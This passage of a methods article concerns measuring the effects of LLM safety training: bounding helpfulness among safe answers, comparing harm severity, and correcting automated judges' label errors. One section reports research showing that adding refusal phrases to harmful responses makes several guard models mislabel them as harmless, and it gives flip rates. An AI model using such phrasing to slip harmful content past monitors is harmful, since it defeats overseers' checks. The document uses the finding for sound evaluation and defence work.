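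| Stratum | Safe with refusal training? | Safe with safe-completion training? | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Yes | Yes | Never harmful |
| Newly safe | No | Yes | Prevented |
| Newly unsafe | Yes | No | Induced |
| Never safe | No | No | Always harmful |

Helpfulness counts under both kinds of training only for the always-safe group, so the effect of the new training on helpfulness is the average change within this group.

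### Trimming the safe answers

Suppose an operator assigns prompts at random to the two models, 1,000 to each, so that the log holds one model's answer to each prompt. These numbers are invented:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 700 | 900 |
| Safe and helpful answers | 455 | 540 |
| Helpful share of safe answers | 65% | 60% |

The new training appears to lower helpfulness by 5 points. To find the effect in the always-safe group, we first assume monotonicity, which here means that the new training never makes a safe answer unsafe. All 700 safe answers from the refusal-trained model then belong to the always-safe group, and 65 percent of them are helpful.

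Because the operator assigned prompts at random, the other model's 900 safe answers should also include about 700 from the always-safe group, or 7/9 of them. The other 200 are newly safe. The log doesn't show which are which, but there are only two extremes to consider:

- If all 200 newly safe answers are helpful, 340 of the 700 always-safe answers are helpful, or 48.6 percent.
- If none of the newly safe answers is helpful, 540 of the 700 are, or 77.1 percent.

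Subtracting 65 percent from each gives an effect between about −16 and +12 points. In general, let *q* be the old safe rate divided by the new one (7/9 here), and let h0 and h1 be the helpful shares of safe answers under the old and new training. Then

max(0, [h1 − (1 − q)] ÷ q) − h0 ≤ effect ≤ min(1, h1 ÷ q) − h0.

The simple comparison's estimate of −5 points is correct only if newly safe answers are as helpful as always-safe ones. That seems unlikely because the refusal-trained model answered those prompts dangerously, and a safe answer to them probably leaves out much of what the user wanted. If only 40 percent of the newly safe answers are helpful, the effect in the always-safe group is +0.7 points instead of −5.

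Lee (2008) developed this trimming method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study a job-training programme. Training can affect who finds work, and only people with jobs have wages to compare. The method also works for scores like OpenAI's, which run from 1 to 4. The analyst ranks the new model's safe answers by score. Removing the top 2/9 and averaging the rest gives the lower bound, and removing the bottom 2/9 instead gives the upper bound.

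Sampling error widens the range further. In the ventilator trial, the bounds on the effect among patients who would survive either way ran from −18 to −2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −27 to +4.

### Four answers to every prompt

Yuan and colleagues report results separately for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, which removes some of the differences between the prompts that each model is averaged over. Within each category, though, they still average over only each model's safe answers, so the averages can cover different prompts for different models.

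This can't explain the large gain on malicious prompts in the controlled pair, because the two models had similar safety rates. If both answered 90 percent of these prompts safely, at least 80 percent of the prompts would be always safe, even without monotonicity. A measured gain of one point would then mean a gain of at least 0.75 points in the always-safe group.

The small gain on dual-use prompts is less certain because safety improved there too. If the safe rate rose from 80 to 89 percent, and the new model's safe answers had an average score of 3, its average in the always-safe group could be anywhere from 2.89 to 3.22. If the measured gain was a tenth of a point, the true gain in that group could be anywhere from about zero to about three tenths.

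OpenAI doesn't need bounds, however, because both models answered every prompt. For each prompt, an analyst can pair each of one model's four answers with each of the other's, making 16 pairs, and keep the pairs in which both answers are safe. If the refusal-trained model answered a prompt safely once and the other model did so four times, that prompt contributes four pairs. Averaging the difference in helpfulness across the remaining pairs compares the models on the same prompts with the same weights. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but its data would allow it. This method can't be used when each prompt is logged under only one condition, because there are no pairs.

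The pairing treats the two models' answers as independent draws, which is a choice of coupling. An analyst could avoid that choice by keeping only prompts for which all eight answers, four from each model, were safe. But four answers can miss an occasional failure. A model that answers a prompt unsafely 10 percent of the time will still give four safe answers 66 percent of the time.

### When training makes some answers unsafe

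As explained earlier, monotonicity is doubtful when safe completions replace refusals. In the controlled pair, Yuan and colleagues observed a small fall in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. They think the additional failures were probably mild, but if the fall wasn't due to chance, even mild failures violate monotonicity.

Without this assumption, we know only that the always-safe group contains between 60 and 70 percent of prompts, given the safe rates of 70 and 90 percent. Both models' safe answers may now include answers to prompts outside the group, so we have to trim both sets.

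The smallest possible group is 600 of the 1,000 prompts. The new model's 900 safe answers include 300 from outside the group, so between 240 and 540 of its 600 answers inside the group are helpful. The refusal-trained model has 100 safe answers from outside the group, so between 355 and 455 of its answers inside are helpful. The effect therefore ranges from −36 points, if the new model has 240 helpful answers and the refusal-trained model has 455, to +31 points, if they have 540 and 355.

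Intermediate assumptions give narrower ranges. The operator might assume that the newly unsafe group is small, as in Mueller and Pearl's ε-limited harm. The operator could instead follow Wu and colleagues and assume that the two outcomes, here safety under each kind of training, are not negatively correlated. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) suggests the same assumption for survival.

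| Assumption | Smallest always-safe share | Effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No newly unsafe prompts | 70% | −16 to +12 points |
| At most 2 percent newly unsafe | 68% | −20 to +15 |
| Safety under the two kinds of training not negatively correlated | 63% | −29 to +25 |
| None | 60% | −36 to +31 |

All four ranges include zero, so the log can't show whether the new training made always-safe answers more or less helpful. Uninformative ranges are a common complaint about the method. Yang and Ding (2018) say in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* that many such ranges are too wide to be useful.

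### Narrower bounds from recorded features

Dividing prompts into groups can help. Suppose monotonicity still holds and the totals are the same as before, but each prompt is now labeled in the log as a general question or a request for instructions.

| | Prompts per model | Safe, old → new | Safe and helpful, old → new | Effect in the always-safe group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 600 | 420 → 540 | 390 → 500 | −2 to +7 points |
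| Requests for instructions | 400 | 280 → 360 | 65 → 40 | −23 to −9 |
| All prompts, from the groups | 1,000 | 700 → 900 | 455 → 540 | −11 to +1 |

The range for all prompts shrinks from about 29 points to about 11. Among general questions, the new model gave 500 helpful answers but only 420 prompts are always safe, so at least 80 of the newly safe answers must be helpful. That rules out the old upper extreme, in which none of them was. Among requests for instructions, there are 80 newly safe answers but only 40 helpful answers in total, so at most 40 of the newly safe answers can be helpful, which rules out the old lower extreme. Unlike the overall figures, the group figures also show that the new training made answers to always-safe requests for instructions less helpful.

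Features narrow the range most when they predict helpfulness well. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, shows that the bounds collapse to a single value if the features predict the outcome perfectly. Her method also lets the direction of monotonicity differ between groups. For malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where safety fell, an analyst could assume that the new training only made answers less safe, and trim the refusal-trained model's answers instead. In her reanalysis of the job-training data, monotonicity failed for the whole population. She let its direction vary, used many more features, and bounded the effect on wages between 4.0 and 4.6 percent.

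To get a single value instead of a range, an analyst could use principal scores, but this requires assuming principal ignorability. Neither this assumption nor monotonicity can be verified from the observed data, as Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Doubly robust estimation and sensitivity analysis with outcomes truncated by death*.

### Severity among answers that were not refused

The same problem affects measures of harm. Suppose a refusal-trained model answers 500 of 1,000 prompts, and 100 of its answers (20 percent) are severely harmful. A safe-completion model answers 900 of the same prompts, and 100 of its answers (about 11 percent) are severely harmful. The share of answers that are severely harmful falls by nearly half only because the second model gives 400 more answers, while the number of severely harmful answers stays the same.

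If the new model answers every prompt the old one did, the group that both models answer has 500 prompts. The new model's 100 severe answers could all be inside this group or all outside it, so the effect on severity within the group lies between −20 points and zero. At −20, all 100 would be answers to prompts the old model refused, so the new training would have removed one set of harms and created another of the same size.

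Yuan and colleagues compare severity only among unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. They conclude that when safe-completion models such as GPT-5 Thinking give unsafe answers, those answers are less harmful.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these percentages alone. Suppose o3 gave unsafe answers to 200 of 1,000 prompts and GPT-5 Thinking to 100. About 85 of o3's answers and 15 of GPT-5 Thinking's would then be moderately or highly harmful. Under monotonicity, 100 prompts are never safe (both models answer them unsafely) and another 100 are newly safe (only o3 does). If o3's 85 worst answers were all to newly safe prompts, GPT-5 Thinking answered those prompts safely but raised the share of moderately or highly harmful answers on the never-safe prompts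 from 0 to 15 percent. If they were all to never-safe prompts, it lowered that share from 85 to 15 percent.

Either way, the number of moderately or highly harmful answers falls from 85 to 15 per 1,000 prompts, which is probably what most people want to know. OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, shows severity only among unsafe answers. The paper's appendix also reports severity as a share of all answers, and severe harm falls by that measure too. In the controlled pair, the share of all answers that human reviewers rated clearly unsafe was also a third lower with safe-completion training.

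Counting every answer requires a harm score for each one, including refusals. The StrongREJECT rubric, which *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses, records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and specific its response is. An analyst can then set the harm of a refusal to zero. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would be a mistake, because, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) warns, a response that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied.

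### One score for every answer

Scoring every answer can also solve the problem with helpfulness. OpenAI's rubric already scores refusals, from 1 for a bare refusal to as much as 3 for one with concrete alternatives, and leaves only unsafe answers unscored. The training reward gives the worst of these zero, and an operator could do the same when comparing models.

If a safe and helpful answer in the invented log counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, the average rises from 45.5 percent with refusal training to 54 percent with safe-completion training. That is a gain of 8.5 points, whereas the comparison among safe answers showed a loss of 5 points. If an unsafe answer counts as −1 because it does as much harm as a helpful answer does good, the gain is 28.5 points. Neither figure requires monotonicity or bounds, because every prompt would have a score under either kind of training and the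 operator assigned the models at random.

Real data can show a similar contrast. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares two training methods on 200 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Its "useful compliance" score is the share of all responses that are helpful and correct and don't refuse without good reason. The score was 68.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.5 percent for a method called ACTOR. Their refusal rates were 19.5 and 14.5 percent, so among answers that weren't refusals the useful share was about 85 percent for both. Looking only at those answers would hide ACTOR's whole advantage, which was that it refused less often. (The advantage is only eight prompts, so it may be partly chance.)

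However, a single score mixes two effects. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, explain that the causal effect on a composite outcome is well defined but combines the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the original outcome. In the invented log, the new model gave 85 more safe and helpful answers. It might have gained 200 from newly safe prompts and lost 115 from always-safe ones, or gained all 85 from always-safe prompts.

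The result also depends on the values chosen. In the rubric from *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025), a well-explained refusal with useful suggestions can score 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as a complete answer. A model that politely refused nearly everything could therefore score very well, so it makes sense to report the refusal rate alongside the helpfulness score, as the rubric allows.

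An operator choosing a model to deploy should use a single score, because users will receive all of the model's answers, including the refusals and the unsafe ones. The operator should fix the score's values before anyone sees the results, and check whether other reasonable values would change the decision. The always-safe comparison is better for checking whether the new training has made answers needlessly vague on prompts the old model already handled safely. A developer who found such a loss could try to correct it without giving up the gain in safety.

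## Harm labels from automated judges

Logs rarely record whether an output was harmful. There are often too many outputs for people to read, so operators usually have a model, called a judge, label them. The judge may be a guard model trained to classify harmful text or a general language model given written instructions.

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs it labels harmless. Suppose a safety prompt has no effect on the share of outputs that are harmful, which is 20 percent with or without it. Suppose also that the judge's specificity is 98 percent in both conditions, but its sensitivity is 90 percent without the prompt and only 60 percent with it, because harmful outputs then often contain refusal phrases that lead the judge to label them harmless.

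| Per 1,000 outputs | Safety prompt off | Safety prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful | 180 | 120 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge labels harmful | 16 | 16 |
| Harm rate according to the judge | 19.6% | 13.6% |

The apparent 6-point reduction in harm from the safety prompt comes from errors in the judge's labels, so randomly assigning prompts to conditions or logging more prompts would not remove it. Judge errors that occur at the same rate in both conditions shrink a real effect but can't create one. If the judge's sensitivity had been 90 percent in both conditions, the judged rates would have been equal.

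An automated judge with high overall accuracy can still bias the estimated effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a simulated drug trial in which the drug's true effect on adverse events was 1.0. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Another annotator was more accurate overall but missed adverse events specifically in the treated group, and produced an estimate of 0.37.

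### Refusal phrases that hide harmful content

A sharp drop in sensitivity is plausible for some guard models. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards from six families on 282 harmful responses from the public benchmark WildGuardTest. They added a refusal phrase to each response without changing the harmful content. The table shows how often at least one of three refusal phrases, placed at the start, changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The last column gives the same figure for three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris."

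| Guard | Sensitivity without added text | Flipped by a refusal phrase | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
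| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The flip rates are shares of all 282 responses, including those the guard had already missed. For WildGuard, the phrase "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" alone produced the 37.7 percent flip rate. It therefore cut the guard's sensitivity from 67 to about 30 percent, or slightly higher if it also turned some misses into detections. Refusal phrases also flipped verdicts when placed in the middle or at the end of a response. On a second benchmark, phrases at the end flipped WildGuard's verdict for 59 percent of harmful responses.

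The likely cause is the training data. Developers often get harmless examples from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful examples from models without that training. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can learn from such data that a refusal phrase means a response is safe. The two Nemotron guards were trained on a wider variety of safe responses, such as offers of alternative help, and refusal phrases affected them little more than the control sentences did. This suggests that the variety helped, but the guards also differ in other ways.

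Feng and colleagues lowered the average flip rate on WildGuardTest from 16.4 to 3.4 percent across the seven guards they treated. They did this without retraining, by switching off a small set of each guard's internal components.

In a real log, the drop in sensitivity depends on how many harmful outputs contain a refusal, which these flip rates don't measure because the researchers inserted the phrases themselves. If half of the harmful outputs began with the phrase that most often flips WildGuard's label when a safety prompt was on, and none did when it was off, WildGuard's sensitivity would be about 49 percent with the prompt and 67 percent without it. A safety prompt or refusal training might produce harmful outputs that contain refusals, if the model starts by declining and then answers anyway, but a filter that replaces whole drafts with a fixed message doesn't.

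General language models can make the same mistake. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 older models two copies of the same text, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. Most preferred the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. When the models compared answers from two different systems, adding apologies to one system's answers had a smaller effect, shifting its win rate by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with human reviewers were not necessarily harder to mislead.

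A filter can also lower the judge's sensitivity without adding any text. Suppose 200 drafts are harmful, and the judge would catch 180 of them. The filter blocks 150 of the harmful drafts and lets 50 through. If the filter and the judge are similar models, the 20 drafts the judge misses may all be among those 50. The judge then catches only 30 of the 50, so its sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 percent. Leaving aside false alarms, the filter would appear to stop 83 percent of the harm when it really stops 75 percent. Operators should therefore avoid judging a filter with a copy of the same model.

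### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can affect its harm labels as much as the text it reads. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions for a judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, all with the same definition of harm. Some sets had it assess each claim separately, and others had it assess the response as a whole. Some also gave it the role of a safety expert. The judge used each set to label six models' responses to 400 harmful requests.

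The measured harm rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the judge's instructions, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the judge's role changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the rates differed by only 2.1 points. The difference also varied by topic and was 39.6 points for copyright requests and zero for harassment. Zhang had no human labels to compare with these verdicts, so the study shows that the harm rate depends on the instructions but not which instructions are best.

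An operator who changes the judge's instructions when the safeguard goes live could mistake the effect of the new wording for a large effect of the safeguard. Keeping the instructions fixed prevents that error, but the estimated effect can still depend on which instructions the operator chooses. For example, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was about 10 points under one set of instructions and 32 points under another. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under some instructions and less harmful under others.

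### Correcting each condition separately

If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can recover the true harm rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. In the example, it gives:

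- off: (0.196 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.176 ÷ 0.88 = 20 percent
- on: (0.136 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.116 ÷ 0.58 = 20 percent.

This correction removes the false reduction only because it uses a separate sensitivity for each condition. If an operator measured sensitivity only with the safety prompt off and applied it to both conditions, the estimated rate with the prompt on would be 0.116 ÷ 0.88, or 13.2 percent, and the false reduction would grow from 6.0 to 6.8 points. Using the average sensitivity of 75 percent for both conditions would be even worse, giving 24.1 percent with the prompt off and 15.9 percent with it on, a false reduction of 8.2 points.

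Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but two judges scored it about 12 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, but the intervals were too wide to show which model was better. They were wide because the judges assessed Gemma's answers poorly, which brought the denominator of the correction formula close to zero and magnified sampling error.

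Error rates can also change with the length of the text. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which one judge recognised 84 percent of successful agent runs among the shortest third but only 18 percent among the longest third. The paper didn't repeat that analysis, which doesn't show that length caused the drop. Still, the drop is a reason for caution when a safeguard makes an agent revise its plans, because the runs may become longer.

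Reusing error rates sometimes works, and a small sample can test it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adjusted a judge's scores using one system's answers, then checked whether the adjustment held for others. It held for three, including one with a different prompt, but was off by 0.31 for a system designed to be unhelpful. (A stronger language model, not a person, supplied the reference labels.)

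### Human labels from both conditions

To measure the judge's errors, human reviewers need to label a random sample of outputs from each condition. They should not see the judge's labels or know whether the safeguard was on. The sample must include outputs that the judge labeled harmless, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal missed harms.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that labelled advertised jobs as remote or not. The jobs it labelled remote passed a check, but it had missed many of the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40 percent too small. Checking a sample of both labelled groups corrected the error.

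The same warning applies to D when a judge decides whether a response is a refusal. Kireyev had WildGuard relabel the responses that another judge had labeled as refusals in GPT-4o-mini's general traffic, and WildGuard disagreed on 82 percent of them. The estimated effect on users was indistinguishable from zero with either set of labels.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a small human-labelled sample with the judge's labels for the whole log:

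estimated rate = judge's rate in the log − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample).

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs from each condition and the samples match the example exactly. With the safety prompt on, the judge misses 80 harmful outputs and raises 16 false alarms, so its rate of 13.6 percent is 6.4 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate is 20 percent. With the safety prompt off, it misses 20 and raises 16 false alarms, so its rate of 19.6 percent is 0.4 points too low, and the corrected rate is also 20 percent.

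*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method gives valid results even when the judge's predictions are poor, although such predictions don't improve precision. But the judge must be independent of the labelled sample, so the operator shouldn't use that sample's human labels to improve the judge's instructions.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of both methods. With 1,000 human labels and 50,000 other outputs in each condition, the standard errors in the example are:

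| Method | Off | On | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The 95 percent interval from prediction-powered inference would extend about 2.3 points either side of zero, which is narrow enough to rule out the false 6-point reduction. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 2.4 times as many of them. With the safety prompt on, correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. A refined version of prediction-powered inference gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative, so a very poor judge has almost no influence on the estimate.

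### When harmful outputs are rare

False alarms become the main problem when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of the content it flags does not break the rule.

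The judge in the example wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless outputs. If 10 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, only about 4 percent of the outputs it flags are harmful. A small change in specificity can then alter the number of flagged outputs more than a safeguard does. In the earlier rare-harm example, a filter lowered harm from 10 to 8 in 10,000. If the filter also raised the judge's specificity from 98.0 to 98.1 percent, false alarms would fall by 10 in 10,000, five times the true reduction in harm.

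Measuring sensitivity also takes many labels, because a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about one harmful output. Finding 100 would mean labelling about 100,000 outputs in each condition.

The table shows roughly how many human labels each condition needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 10 to 8 in 10,000. It assumes 90 percent sensitivity in both conditions, a very large log and the refined version of prediction-powered inference.

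| How people choose outputs to label | Judge's specificity | Labels per condition |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no judge | – | 350,000 |
| At random | 98% | 340,000 |
| At random | 99.9% | 210,000 |
| More often if the judge flagged them | 98% | 70,000 |

In the last row, human labellers spend about 30 percent of their effort on the 2 percent of outputs that the judge flagged. Weighting each label by the inverse of its output's chance of selection keeps the heavier sampling of flagged outputs from biasing the estimate. Dobi and colleagues use the same principle to choose content for labelling. They also give unflagged content some chance of selection so that missed violations can enter the sample.

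Even 70,000 labels per condition requires a lot of reading, and the log would need about a million outputs per condition to contain enough flagged ones. For very rare harms, an operator may be able to detect only large effects.

### False signs of induced harm

Label errors can also make harm appear where the safeguard caused none. Suppose the operator reruns 1,000 prompts under both conditions, using the judge from the first example. The safety prompt still has no effect, so 200 prompts are always harmful and 800 are never harmful. If the judge's errors under the two conditions are independent, its labels give:

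| | Always harmful (200) | Never harmful (800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears prevented | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Harm appears induced | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The judge's labels put 28 prompts in the induced stratum, which seems to refute monotonicity, although that stratum is empty.

When each prompt is logged under one condition, judge errors can make a subgroup's harm rate appear to rise with the safeguard on, which would refute monotonicity if the labels were correct. Suppose a safety prompt lowers the true harm rate among messages from people in distress from 5 to 4 percent. It also makes the model mention self-harm more often, so the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers. The judge's specificity falls from 98 to 94 percent, while its sensitivity stays at 90 percent. The judged harm rate then rises from 6.4 to 9.4 percent, so the safety prompt appears to induce harm in at least 3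 percent of these conversations. Correcting each condition's rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that condition recovers the true fall from 5 to 4 percent.

Refusal phrases can also bias a judge's labels. Command R, one of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, tended to rate a text as less safe when it began with an apology. With such a judge, a safeguard that adds apologies could appear to cause harm.

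Judge errors can also hide a real increase in harm, which is at least as worrying. If the safety prompt in the first example raised the true harm rate from 20 to 28 percent, the judge would label 18.2 percent of outputs harmful with the prompt on and 19.6 percent with it off. This 8-point increase would look like a small improvement, and the test would find no evidence against monotonicity.

An analyst who sees harm rise in a subgroup should have people label new samples from that subgroup under both conditions. Error rates measured across the whole log aren't enough, because the automated judge may make different mistakes on messages from people in distress than on requests for malware.
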